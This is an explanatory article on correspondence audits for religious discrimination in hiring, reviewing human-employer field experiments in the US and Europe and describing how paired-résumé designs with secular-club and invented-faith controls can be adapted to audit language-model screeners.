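# Paired-Résumé Audits for Religious Discrimination by Language Models in Hiring and Lending

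## How a paired-résumé audit works and what counts as religious discrimination by proxy

In a correspondence audit, a researcher tests for discrimination by sending a decision-maker written applications that are identical except for a randomly assigned signal of identity, such as a name, a club, a language or a photograph, and comparing the decisions. Economists and sociologists developed the method to study human employers, mostly with names that suggest race or ethnic origin. Since 2023 researchers have also used it to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as screeners. A screener is the person or model that scores, ranks, shortlists or rejects applications at the first stage.

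Employers already use AI to screen résumés. SHRM, an American human-resources association, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for its report *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that about 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting, and that screening and matching résumés was among the most common uses. Employment law in the United States and the European Union prohibits religious discrimination, but most audits of language models vary only race and gender.

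### The field experiments

Survey data cannot easily show whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. If Black and White workers with similar survey answers earn different amounts, the cause could be discrimination or something the survey did not measure. Researchers first tried to solve this problem by sending pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but two actors never match completely, and they know the purpose of the study.

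Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used fictitious résumés instead of live applicants. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They sent most advertisers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and in each pair randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one and a distinctively White name to the other. They chose the names based on their frequency by race in Massachusetts birth certificates. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records but which many people did not identify that way.

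Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Applicants with White names needed to send about ten résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names needed to send about fifteen. Employers treated the two groups equally for most advertisements, usually because they called nobody. They favored the White names for 8.4% of advertisements and the African-American names for 3.5%.

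Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger version, sending 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Each job received up to eight applications, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for other applicant characteristics, they found that a distinctively Black name lowered the contact rate by 2.1 points.

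Companies varied widely around that average. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, yet some firms clearly favored men and others women. Neither experiment tested religion, but an auditor of religious discrimination should expect the same problem, since a screener that penalizes Muslim applicants for some jobs and favors them for others could show no gap overall.

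### The paired gap

The main result of such an audit is the paired gap, the average signed difference in outcome between applications that differ only in the signal. For *n* applications, where Y is the outcome and A and B are the two signals:

Paired gap = (1/*n*) × Σ [Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B)]

Suppose an auditor makes two versions of each of ten résumés. Version A lists volunteer work at a mosque, and version B lists the same work at a community center. Y is 1 if the screener advances the application and 0 otherwise.

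| Number of pairs | Version A (mosque) | Version B (community center) | A minus B in each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | advance | advance | 0 |
| 2 | reject | reject | 0 |
| 3 | reject | advance | −1 |
| 1 | advance | reject | +1 |

The differences sum to −2, and dividing by ten gives a paired gap of −0.2, or 20 percentage points against the mosque version. Only the four pairs with different decisions contribute to this gap, and four is far too few to support a conclusion. If each of those pairs were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur more than half the time.

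Every application has two potential outcomes, Y(A) and Y(B), one under each signal. With human employers, the auditor can normally observe only one of them, because a recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore sent each employer different résumés and assigned the names at random. Over thousands of applications, this spreads experience, schooling and layout about evenly across the names, so that the résumés are alike on average. The difference between the two average callback rates therefore estimates the signal's average causal effect, which is the average of Y(A) − Y(B).

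Language models make paired audits easier because an auditor can submit the same résumé twice in separate requests, without the first affecting the second, and observe both outcomes. Randomizing the names still matters, because any single name may have its own associations.

In either case the audit measures the effect of the signal, which is not quite the same as the effect of belonging to the group. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they had assigned names, not race, and that their results did not represent African-Americans without such distinctive names. The distinction appears to matter a great deal for language models. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and legal rights. They indicated the user's race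 or gender through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement. For race, they measured how much each cue changed the answers compared with asking the same question without a cue. The changes were almost identical for Black and White users given the same kind of cue, with a correlation of about 0.98, but the correlation was only about 0.66 for one group given different kinds of cue. The gap between groups changed in size from cue to cue, and sometimes in direction. The study did not cover religion or hiring decisions, but it is a good reason to distrust any audit that uses only one signal.

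### A language model as screener

A language model generates text in response to a written prompt. To use it as a screener, an employer or auditor writes a prompt containing the job advertisement, the résumé and an instruction about what to return.

The prompt can be very short. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a candidate profile and the firm, job title, location and date of a real posting, and accepted only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The two profiles in a pair differed only in the name. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, to zero.

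Other audits require more output from the model. In the supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues gave models a description of a teaching job, a résumé and an interview transcript. The models wrote a paragraph on the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, then rated the candidate from 1 to 5 on professionalism, experience, fit and whether to hire. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked for an estimated salary, a ranked list of ten suitable jobs and a short recommendation. All three audits concern race and gender, although Keita and colleagues include Arab-coded résumés.

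The meaning of a paired gap depends on whether the model gives a yes-or-no answer or a score. A gap in yes-or-no answers is a difference in selection rates, much like a callback gap. A gap in scores matters to an applicant only if it moves them across the employer's cut-off. When Gaebler and colleagues converted their ratings into hypothetical hiring decisions, the differences between groups were a few percentage points and were largest at the strictest cut-offs. Scores also vary by chance. In preliminary tests at the models' default settings, ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point on the five-point scale.

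Rankings and head-to-head choices pose another problem, because the prompt may force the model to choose between two equal candidates. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines whether gaps in these pairwise comparisons reflect discrimination or just the response format.

These experiments also differ from actual hiring, where an employer's system may use a different prompt, add its own filters or pass the result to a recruiter. Keita and colleagues describe their outputs as a model's judgments about résumés, not observed employer decisions, and the same description fits the other audits.

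### Why religion is harder to audit than race or gender

Applicants seldom state their religion. Devos, Lippens and Baert (2026) point out in *Religion Versus Religiosity* that employers usually infer it from a name, a visible symbol or an activity. In audit design, these signals are called inferred cues, as distinct from stated cues, which name the religion outright.

Names are the most common cue for inferring religion, and also the most ambiguous. A Turkish name suggests both Turkish origin and Islam, so if employers reject applicants with Turkish names more often, the gap alone cannot show whether they reacted to origin or religion. The two are strongly but imperfectly linked. Devos and colleagues cite figures showing that 88.1% of migrants born in Turkey identify as Muslim and 83.5% of migrants born in Poland identify as Christian. Clothing presents a similar problem. Only Muslim women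 wear the Muslim headscarf, so experiments that use it measure the combined effect of religion, gender and often ethnic origin.

A club or volunteer position can signal religion more directly, but it also conveys other information. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered signaling race through membership in a minority organization but decided against it because they felt the affiliation might convey more than race. Auditors of religion often have little choice but to use such affiliations. Volunteering at a church may suggest reliability, free time or political views as well as Christianity, so the comparison résumé needs a secular activity of about equal value. Kline and colleagues, who faced the same issue with sexual orientation, listed LGBTQ clubs on some résumés and political or academic clubs on others to separate the effect of the particular club from the effect of listing any club.

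Religious audits also have to separate affiliation from religiosity, a distinction that race and gender audits do not have to make. Affiliation is the religion a person belongs to or is thought to belong to, and religiosity is how strongly the person practises it or is thought to. An employer might object to Islam in particular or to visible devotion of any kind, and Devos and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know which. A résumé line about a mosque signals both affiliation and religiosity, so an audit that relies on that line alone cannot separate their effects.

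### Three meanings of proxy discrimination

Religion is rarely explicit, so most concern about religious bias in screening is about proxies. A proxy is a feature that correlates with religion closely enough that acting on it treats religious groups differently. There is less agreement about what makes using a proxy discriminatory. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the definitions in earlier research and concluded that no single one was clearly correct. The definitions combine elements such as how well a feature can reveal the protected trait, whether the decision uses the feature, and whether outcomes are unequal. In hiring cases involving religion, "proxy discrimination" covers at least three different processes.

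**Inferring religion and reacting to it.** A model may read that an applicant volunteers at a mosque, infer that the applicant is Muslim and lower the score because of it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines a proxy similarly, as an intermediate computation that predicts the protected trait and affects the output. An audit needs evidence of both the inference and its effect on the score. Gaebler and colleagues tested the inference by asking the models, in separate requests, to identify each applicant's race and gender, and the answers mostly matched the intended identity. This check cannot show that the inference affected the score. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes the same point with surnames. A model may link a surname to an elite university, but that alone does not show that it will favor the surname in a later decision.

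**A model can react to a correlated feature without inferring religion.** It might give lower scores to résumés listing Arabic only because few of the successful résumés in its training data did. Muslim applicants would then score lower on average, even if no step in the computation represented Islam. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives names and languages spoken at home as examples of potential proxies.

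Almost any feature has some weak correlation with a sensitive trait, so it is hard to decide which features count as proxies. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but it predicts the disease in its own right, and it would be odd to call its use racial discrimination. Knowledge of Hebrew is arguably similar when the job is translating Hebrew. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reports a narrower definition from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, in which proxy discrimination occurs when a feature is predictive because of its association with the protected characteristic.

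**A model can apply a neutral rule that burdens religious practice.** Suppose an employer instructs the model to reject anyone who cannot work on Saturdays. The rule is the same for everyone, and the model doesn't have to guess anyone's religion to apply it, but it excludes Jews and Seventh-day Adventists who keep the Sabbath.

A standard name-swap audit is poorly suited to finding most religious discrimination by proxy. It can show that changing the name changes the model's output, but not whether religion, origin or the name itself caused the change. If both versions of a résumé list Arabic as a language, or both state that the applicant is unavailable on Saturdays, any penalty for that detail applies to both and the gap between them is zero. To measure those effects, an auditor has to vary the language or availability, or compare selection rates among real applicants.

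US law divides the cases differently, into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers religion along with race and sex, and Kline and colleagues argue that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race or sex has engaged in disparate treatment whatever the motive. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In 2019, the federal agency that enforces Title VII sued a trucking company over a physical-abilities test that allegedly had a disparate impact on women.

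Lowering a score because an applicant seems Muslim fits disparate treatment, and the Saturday rule fits disparate impact. The model that marks down Arabic is harder to classify. Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a subset of disparate impact. On that reading, whether the lower score is lawful would depend largely on whether the employer could show a business need for it.

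## A religious group on the résumé: the New England and American South experiments

Two American field experiments tested for religious discrimination by changing a single word on a résumé. Wright, Wallace and colleagues (2013) reported the first in *Religious Affiliation and Hiring Discrimination in New England*, and Wallace, Wright and Hyde (2014) repeated it in the American South. Both tested human employers, but they included two controls that most later audits lack: a secular club and a fictitious religion.

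University of Connecticut researchers wrote résumés for four fictitious recent graduates, two men and two women. According to UConn Today's *Great Resume, Too Bad About Your Religion*, human-resources professionals reviewed the résumés, which differed enough that an employer could receive all four without becoming suspicious. The team sent 6,400 applications to 1,600 job postings in New England, then 3,200 to employers within 150 miles of two large Southern cities. Religion News Service's *Got religion on campus?* reported that the jobs were entry-level openings on CareerBuilder in sales, information technology and other fields.

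Every applicant had held office in a campus group. According to Bradley Wright's *Your Faith Might Cost You Your Next Job*, in Christianity Today, one had been president of the "University ____ Student Group" and another treasurer of the "University ____ Association." For each job, the researchers filled the blank at random with Catholic, Evangelical Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Pagan, Atheist or Wallonian, or left out the religion. Wallonia is a region of Belgium, and there is no Wallonian religion. An even split would put about 800 résumés in each of the eight groups in New England and about 400 in each in the South.

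### The results, and why the percentages differ

Wright reported that, across both regions, employers made about 20 calls and emails per 100 résumés listing the generic student group and 12.6 per 100 listing the Muslim group. If these figures are the shares of résumés that got a response, with about 1,200 résumés per group, the gap is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

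Accounts of the two studies give many other percentages, most of which differ because they measure different outcomes. The table shows the drop in responses compared with the generic student group, using figures from UConn Today, Religion News Service and Jewish World Review. A dash marks a figure that none of the three gives.

| Region and applicants | Emails | Phone calls | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
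| New England, any religious identity | – | 24% | 19% |
| New England, Muslim | 32% | 48% | 33% |
| South, any religious identity | 29% | 33% | 26% |
| South, Muslim | 38% | 54% | – |

The 26% in the last column probably measures the drop in applications that drew at least one response, not the drop in total contacts. Religious applicants in the South received 29% fewer emails and 33% fewer calls, so their total contacts should have fallen by between 29% and 33%. Counting applications instead means that an employer who both called and emailed counts once. If religious applicants lost an especially large share of these double responses, the combined drop would be smaller than the drop in either emails or calls.

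The size of the percentage gap depends on the baseline. Wright wrote that the control group received 20% more callbacks than the average of the other seven groups, so those groups averaged about 17% fewer than the control group.

In the South, Muslims received 54% fewer phone calls than the control group according to UConn Today and Religion News Service, but 58% fewer according to Jewish World Review. All three compare phone calls with the same control group, so the gap cannot come from a different outcome or baseline. The university's figure of 54% is safer to use.

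AFA Journal's *Faithful need not apply* (2014) reported that 18.2% of control résumés in the South drew a response. A 26% drop from that rate gives about 13.5% for religious applicants, a gap of nearly five percentage points.

The figures for the other groups are less complete. In New England, Catholics were 29% less likely than the control group to get a call, pagans were 27% less likely, and Wallonians did slightly worse than pagans. For the South, The Society Pages' *Religion and Your Resume* (2014) quotes the researchers' ranking: Muslims, pagans and atheists fared worst, Catholics and Wallonians faced moderate discrimination, evangelicals faced little, and Jews faced none that the researchers could discern. The National Catholic Register's *Religious Identity May Hurt Job Applicants' Chances* gives a different order for the South, with pagans near the top alongside evangelicals.

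That disagreement is not worth much effort to resolve, because the order of the groups in the middle may be mostly noise. With 400 résumés per group and response rates near 14%, a difference of up to about five points between two groups is within the usual margin of error. Muslims, however, ranked low in both regions and on both outcomes.

Press reports also disagreed about Jewish applicants. Levitt (2014), in *Survey Says Resumes Listing Jewish Affiliation Get More Callbacks*, reported that listing a Jewish group raised an applicant's chances, but UConn Today describes Jewish applicants in the South as almost matching the control group. The two accounts are consistent if the advantage was over other religious applicants, as Sokol summarized it in *Religious minorities in American South experience discrimination... except for Jews*.

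### What the secular club and the invented faith control for

A religious signal needs to be compared with a secular activity of equal value, and the generic student group provides one. Every applicant was president or treasurer of a group, so leadership and experience stayed constant and only the religious word differed.

The invented faith answers a different question. Employers can have no stereotypes about Wallonian beliefs and no history with Wallonians, so a penalty for the Wallonian group suggests a reaction to disclosing any religion. Together, the two controls split the Muslim penalty into two parts:

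Muslim − secular club = (invented faith − secular club) + (Muslim − invented faith)

The first term on the right is the effect of disclosing a religion, and the second is the effect of that religion being Islam. In New England, the drop in phone calls was 48% for Muslim applicants and somewhat more than 27% for Wallonian applicants, whose religion the researchers made up. On these rough figures, Wallonian applicants would have faced more than half of the Muslim penalty.

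Michael Wallace attributed the Wallonian result to "a fear of the unknown." If he is right, the first term combines the effects of disclosure and unfamiliarity. But Catholicism is well known in New England, and Catholics lost about as many calls as Wallonians did, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main cause there.

Atheists also did poorly, which suggests that employers were reacting to any declared position on religion. The researchers had expected something like this from secularization theory, which holds that modern societies increasingly treat religion as a private matter. The New England paper argues, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, that secularization has become a norm about where people may express religion, and that employers enforce that norm even to the point of discrimination.

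Not all experiments find such a penalty. *Religious affiliation seldom seems to influence hiring or competence ratings* draws the overall conclusion in its title from studies in Sweden and the United States. Participants in those studies rated applicants, whereas the Connecticut team measured what employers did with applications they believed were real.

Both controls have weaknesses. An employer might mistake a "University Student Association" for the student government, which is larger and more prestigious than most religious clubs. The control résumés would then look stronger for a reason unrelated to religion, and all seven penalties would be too large. Comparisons among the seven named groups, such as Muslim against Wallonian, avoid this problem because they don't use the generic group.

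The name "University Wallonian Student Group" is also ambiguous. Nothing in it identifies the group as religious, and an employer who had heard of Wallonia, a region of Belgium, could have read it as a club for Belgians. In that case the penalty might partly reflect a reaction to foreign origin.

### Majority names and the Muslim applicant

The main limit of both experiments is that the applicants' names had no obvious ethnic or religious connection, a deliberate choice that kept origin from varying along with religion. An American employer who sees a Muslim student leader with a conventional Anglo-American name may well assume the applicant is a convert, and may treat a convert differently from a Muslim whose parents came from Pakistan or Egypt. Devos and colleagues therefore conclude that the evidence applies only to the ethnic majority.

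Wright and Wallace both expected that Arabic or Muslim names would have increased the penalty. That seems plausible, but their experiments cannot test it, and such names would also have signaled origin. Experiments in France and elsewhere in Europe avoid this confound by varying religion while holding origin constant.

Another reason Wright gave for thinking the measured penalty was too small is that some employers probably never noticed the word "Muslim." The résumés may also have signaled more than membership, because a president or treasurer of a religious group probably looks more devout than an ordinary member. The experiments therefore measured the effects of affiliation and religiosity together.

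### Moving the signal to Facebook

Another problem with listing a religious club on a résumé is that an employer may object to the applicant's choice to mention it instead of to the religion. Acquisti and Fong (2016), in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, avoided this problem by leaving religion off the résumé and putting it on a Facebook profile, where an employer would see it only after searching for the applicant's name.

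In 2013, the researchers sent one application to each of more than 4,000 private employers with technical, managerial or analytic openings. About half the applications were for a Muslim or a Christian candidate, and the rest were for a gay or a straight candidate whose profile gave no religion. The Muslim and Christian candidates were both called Adam, a name common to both religions, and had similar-sounding invented surnames. In a test with 496 online participants, the names alone did not suggest different religions. The two candidates' profiles showed the same photograph of a white man but differed in the religion field, interests, quotations and background image, which the researchers adapted from real profiles. The Muslim profile also listed Arabic, which may have hinted at the candidate's origin.

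Nationally, 12.64% of employers called back the Christian candidate and 10.96% called back the Muslim candidate. The Muslim candidate received 13% fewer callbacks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most employers probably never saw the religious signal. Acquisti and Fong estimated from Google and LinkedIn data that about 29% had searched for the candidates, with a lower bound of about 10%. If only those 29% could react to the signal, the national gap of 1.7 points would correspond to a gap of nearly six points among employers who searched.

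The political breakdown is the result for which the experiment is best known.

| Where the employer was | Christian callback rate | Muslim callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most Republican states | 17.31% of 52 | 2.27% of 44 |
| Politically mixed states | 13.04% of 560 | 11.05% of 552 |
| Ten most Democratic states | 11.61% of 448 | 11.74% of 426 |
| Republican counties | 22.58% of 62 | 6.25% of 64 |
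| Democratic counties | 12.13% of 610 | 12.37% of 574 |

The gaps in the Republican areas are statistically significant and remain under many changes to the analysis, and Acquisti and Fong's 2020 version in *Management Science* also reports bias there. But the rates for Republican states come from nine callbacks for the Christian and one for the Muslim. To explain those rates, Acquisti and Fong worked through an example in which 30% of employers search. About 52% of those employers would have to call back the Christian and 2% the Muslim. A real bias of that size is possible, but with so few callbacks the true gap could also be much smaller.

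The gay and straight candidates provide a neutral benchmark, and the results against it depend on how the researchers define a Republican area. In Republican states, employers called back 14.77% of these candidates. The Muslim candidate did significantly worse than that, and the Christian candidate did not do significantly better. In Republican counties, where the benchmark was 9.00%, the Christian candidate did significantly better and the Muslim candidate did not do significantly worse. Comparing only the Muslim and Christian candidates would have shown a large gap in both places, but not whether employers were penalizing one or favoring the other.

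### Jewish and Israeli signals in 2024

In 2024, the economist Bryan Tomlin tested a different set of signals in a study sponsored by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism. For *Jewish and Israeli Americans Face Discrimination in the Job Market*, he emailed 3,000 employers who had advertised for administrative assistants on Craigslist. Each employer heard from one applicant, chosen at random. Kristen Miller was the control, Rebecca Cohen the Jewish applicant and Lia Avraham the Israeli applicant.

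Each résumé carried four further signals: the focus of a literature degree, a former restaurant job, a youth sports organization and a second language. Cohen had worked at a Jewish deli and volunteered for a Jewish sports group. Miller had worked at an Italian restaurant and volunteered for an Irish American sports association, according to The Forward's *Jews and Israelis may face hiring discrimination in the U.S., study finds*. All three women had visible ties to an ethnic community, which makes Miller's résumé a more careful control than one without such ties.

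Miller received a positive response to 17.4% of her inquiries, Cohen to 14% and Avraham to 12.5%. Cohen would have to send 24% more inquiries than Miller, and Avraham 39% more, to get the same number of positive responses. Some employers answered Avraham in Hebrew, so at least a few had noticed the signals.

Tomlin used one name per group, so the results cannot separate a reaction to Jewish applicants from a reaction to the name Rebecca Cohen. The name, deli, degree and sports group also changed together, and they convey ethnicity at least as much as religious belief. The Israeli applicant's résumé conveys national origin as well. The difference between Cohen and Avraham was 1.5 points, about the size of its standard error, so the data do not establish that employers treated the Israeli applicant worse than the Jewish one.

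The sample was also somewhat small for the effect Tomlin found. In his preregistered plan, *Labor market treatment of Jewish and Israeli Americans* (2024), he expected to be able to detect gaps of a little under five points. The Jewish gap was 3.4 points, with a *p*-value of 0.038. With about 1,000 applications per group, an experiment would detect a true gap of that size only slightly more than half the time. The evidence for the Israeli gap is stronger, at 4.9 points and a *p*-value of 0.002. The plan also defined the outcome somewhat loosely, as a "positive response" in the usual sense of earlier research, although Tomlin reports that other definitions gave similar results.

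For a follow-up in public schools, *K12 Labor market for Jewish Americans* (2025), Tomlin reduced the signals to a name and a youth-mentoring organization. That makes any gap easier to interpret, though it still would not separate the effect of the name from that of the affiliation.

The Connecticut experiments included Jewish applicants and found no discernible discrimination against them in the South. The Forward overlooked this work when it described the 2024 study as the first rigorous attempt in decades to measure antisemitism among employers. The two findings are compatible, since a comparison of 400 résumés with another 400 could easily miss a gap of three or four percentage points. The studies also differ in their signals, jobs, regions and dates, and Tomlin's fieldwork took place during the Israel–Hamas war, so comparing them cannot show whether antisemitism in hiring has grown.

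### Copying the design for a language model

An audit of a language model should first copy these experiments' use of a secular club for comparison. The club entry should match the religious one in office, dates and duties, and the two groups should have about the same size and prestige, so that only religion differs. "Treasurer, University Chess Association" is a better match for "Treasurer, University Muslim Association" than a role in a body that sounds like the student government. Any one club has its own associations (chess may suggest analytical ability), so the auditor should rotate several.

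The second thing to copy is the placebo faith, an invented religion that serves the same purpose as the Wallonian group. "Wallonian" itself would be a poor choice because a model's training data probably includes both mentions of the Belgian region and articles about these experiments. A newly coined name is safer, in a phrase that identifies it as a religion, such as "student fellowship of the ____ faith." The real religions then need the same phrasing. In a separate request, the auditor can ask the model what kind of group it is, and drop any name that the model identifies as a nationality or a fictional people. Several coined names are better than one, because the sound of a name may suggest a language or region.

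The auditor can then compare a model's scores for all versions of one résumé. If the Muslim and placebo versions score equally far below the secular one, the model is probably penalizing disclosed religion in general. If the placebo version scores about the same as the secular one and the Muslim version scores lower, the penalty is specific to the Muslim signal.

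## Separating religion from origin: experiments in France, five European countries and Belgium

The American campus-group experiments used majority names, so they provide little evidence about Muslims from immigrant families. Many European hiring experiments use immigrant names instead, which makes it hard to separate the effects of religion and origin.

Valfort (2018), in *Anti-Muslim Discrimination in France*, illustrates this with an earlier experiment in the Paris area that compared applicants called Yassine Mokraoui and Clément Meunier. A recruiter who reads the name Yassine Mokraoui would infer that the applicant's family comes from North Africa and that he probably grew up Muslim. Sending more applications would measure the combined effect of these two signals more precisely, but would not separate them.

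### A model with four cells

To separate the two causes, a researcher has to vary them independently, which is called a factorial design. The smallest version has four kinds of applicant. These callback rates are invented:

| | Christian | Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| Majority origin | 20% | 14% |
| Minority origin | 15% | 5% |

Let origin be 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority, and let religion be 0 for Christians and 1 for Muslims. The callback rate Y is then:

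Y = a + b₁·origin + b₂·religion + b₃·(origin × religion)

The table gives each term:

- a is the rate when origin and religion are both 0, which is 20%.
- b₁ is the effect of minority origin among Christians: 15 − 20 = −5 points.
- b₂ is the effect of being Muslim among majority applicants: 14 − 20 = −6 points.
- b₃ is what remains in the last cell. The separate effects predict 20 − 5 − 6 = 9%, but the rate is 5%, so b₃ = −4 points.

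The last term is the interaction effect, which is the difference between the effect of two identities combined and the sum of their separate effects. An experiment that compared only Meunier with Mokraoui would find rates of 20% and 5%. The 15-point gap is the sum of b₁, b₂ and b₃, but countless other values of the three terms would give the same total.

b₂ is the effect of being Muslim for majority applicants only, which is −6 points. For minority applicants the effect is b₂ + b₃, or −10 points. Experiments with majority names, such as the American ones, estimate the first effect, while experiments that compare Christians and Muslims from one immigrant group estimate the second, so their results could differ and both be right.

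The interaction can also be positive. If the last cell were 12%, b₃ would be +3, and the two penalties would overlap. This could happen if some employers reject anyone who seems at all foreign, so that a second sign of difference lowers the applicant's chances only a little more.

The size of b₃, and sometimes its sign, depends on the scale. If the last cell were 10.5%, Muslims would lose 30% of their callbacks in both rows, so there would be no interaction on a relative scale, but b₃ would be +1.5 in percentage points. An auditor should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

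With a language model, an auditor can test all four combinations on one résumé and calculate its b₃ directly. The auditor still needs many résumés, generally more than estimating a simple gap requires.

### Lebanese applicants in France

Valfort held origin constant by making every applicant an immigrant from Beirut who had moved to France in 2003 and become a French citizen in 2008. They all had the surname Haddad, which is very common in Lebanon and used by both Christians and Muslims. Their first names and schools showed the religion they had grown up in. Michel and Nathalie had attended a Catholic school in Beirut, while Mohammed and Samira had attended a Muslim one. Both schools taught in French and Arabic, so recruiters had no reason to doubt the Muslim applicants' French.

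Valfort signaled religiosity separately, through volunteer work as a Scout leader. Religious applicants belonged to the Catholic or the Muslim Scouting association, and non-religious applicants to one that describes itself as *laïc*, or secular. To check how employers read this signal, Valfort later surveyed 206 similar recruiters. About three-quarters thought religion was important to a leader in the Catholic or Muslim association, and 62% thought it was unimportant to a leader in the secular one.

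Between September 2013 and September 2014, Valfort answered 6,231 advertisements for accountants and accounting clerks, sending one randomly chosen application to each. The main comparison of Christians and Muslims uses 3,331 of these applications. The rest tested other names and Jewish applicants.

Employers called back 18.4% of applicants of Christian culture and 11.7% of those of Muslim culture. Religiosity changed the gap a great deal:

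| | Non-religious | Religious |
|---|---|---|
| Christian culture | 16.1% | about 20.7% |
| Muslim culture | 12.9% | about 10.5% |

The figures for religious applicants are derived from the overall averages, given that about half of each group was religious. By these figures, a religious Muslim had to send about twice as many applications per callback as a religious Christian.

The same kind of model describes this table, with religiosity in place of origin. After adjusting for the job, firm and region, Valfort estimated an effect of −3.4 points for Muslim culture among non-religious applicants, +4.1 points for religiosity among Christians, and −6.5 points for the interaction. The estimated difference for a religious Muslim relative to a non-religious Christian was therefore −3.4 + 4.1 − 6.5 = −5.8 points.

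The 3.4-point gap between non-religious applicants was not statistically significant, and Valfort concludes that recruiters did not discriminate against non-religious Muslims. The data do not establish this. The 95% confidence interval runs from a penalty of nearly 8 points to an advantage of about 1 point, so a substantial penalty is still possible.

Most of the interaction between religion and religiosity came from Christian applicants. Religiosity raised their callback rate by a statistically significant 4.1 percentage points, while it lowered the Muslim rate by 2.4 points, which could be chance. Valfort's result therefore reflects employers rewarding religious Christians at least as much as punishing religious Muslims, which an experiment with only Muslim applicants could not have shown.

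#### Men and women

The gap was largest among religious men, with callback rates of 17.9% for Christians and 4.7% for Muslims. Among religious women it was about 7 points. Valfort estimated the difference between the male and female gaps, an interaction effect, at 6 points, significant only at the 10% level.

The male result also depends heavily on religious Christian men with outstanding résumés. Valfort varied résumé quality, and this group received callbacks 26.4% of the time, compared with 9.4% for non-religious Christian men with equally strong résumés. The overall rate for religious Christian men was 17.9%, which implies that those with merely good résumés received callbacks only about 9% of the time. Each of these groups had about 200 applications. There is no obvious reason why an association with Catholic Scouts would nearly triple callbacks for men with outstanding résumés and do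 nothing for those with good ones, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

Valfort argues that most of the discrimination was statistical, meaning that employers use religion to guess at something they cannot observe, such as the risk of conflict over religious practice at work. If so, a strong enough résumé can outweigh the guess. The results for women fit this explanation, since religious Muslim women with outstanding résumés were only 2.3 points behind their Christian counterparts. But among men with outstanding résumés the gap was 21.2 points, and across the whole sample better résumés did not significantly reduce the Muslim penalty.

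#### Was it the religion or the name?

Unfamiliar first names probably explain little of the Muslim applicants' lower callback rate. Employers may have preferred the Christians, Michel and Nathalie, to the Muslims, Mohammed and Samira, because the Christians' names seemed more French. But Dov is not a common name in France either, and the callback rate for Valfort's Jewish applicants, Dov and Esther Haddad, was only 1.8 points below the Christians', a difference that could easily be chance. An Arabic name may still have associations that a Hebrew one lacks. The Jewish applicants' results also make it less likely that employers were penalizing every minority religion equally.

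The result does not seem limited to Lebanese applicants. In an earlier French experiment, Valfort, Claire Adida and David Laitin compared two women of Senegalese background, Marie Diouf, a Catholic, and Khadija Diouf, a Muslim. Marie was 2.5 times as likely as Khadija to get an interview. The ratio for comparable Lebanese women was 2.2.

### One extra word in five countries

For *Muslim by default or religious discrimination?* (2019), Di Stasio, Lancee and colleagues applied for jobs in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom from July 2016 to December 2017. The jobs were in six occupations, ranging from cook to software developer. Each minority applicant had roots in one of 15 countries with sizable Muslim populations and had grown up in the country where they were applying. Each employer received one application.

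Every applicant volunteered at a community center, doing work relevant to the job. Cooks, for example, helped prepare meals for open days. For some minority applicants it was a "Muslim" community center, and for the others a "local" one. The researchers call the second group "Muslims by default," because employers may assume from their origin alone that they are Muslim.

The table shows the percentage of applications that received any positive response. The last two columns give the differences, in percentage points, between Muslims by default and the majority, and between disclosed Muslims and Muslims by default.

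| Country | Majority | Muslim by default | Disclosed Muslim | Origin gap | Disclosure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 50.6 | 44.3 | 40.6 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| Netherlands | 53.4 | 40.8 | 35.3 | −12.6 | −5.5 |
| Norway | 32.2 | 16.6 | 10.9 | −15.6 | −5.7 |
| Spain | 17.2 | 19.2 | 16.3 | +2.0 | −2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 24.2 | 13.9 | 12.4 | −10.3 | −1.5 |

After adjusting for country, occupation and whether the applicant was an immigrant or the child of immigrants, Di Stasio and colleagues estimated an origin gap of 6.6 points and a disclosure gap of 3.7 points, both statistically significant. If religion is coded 0 for secular volunteering and 1 for Muslim volunteering, the origin gap is b₁ and the disclosure gap is b₂ + b₃. No majority applicant volunteered at a Muslim center, so the experiment cannot separate b₂ from b₃.

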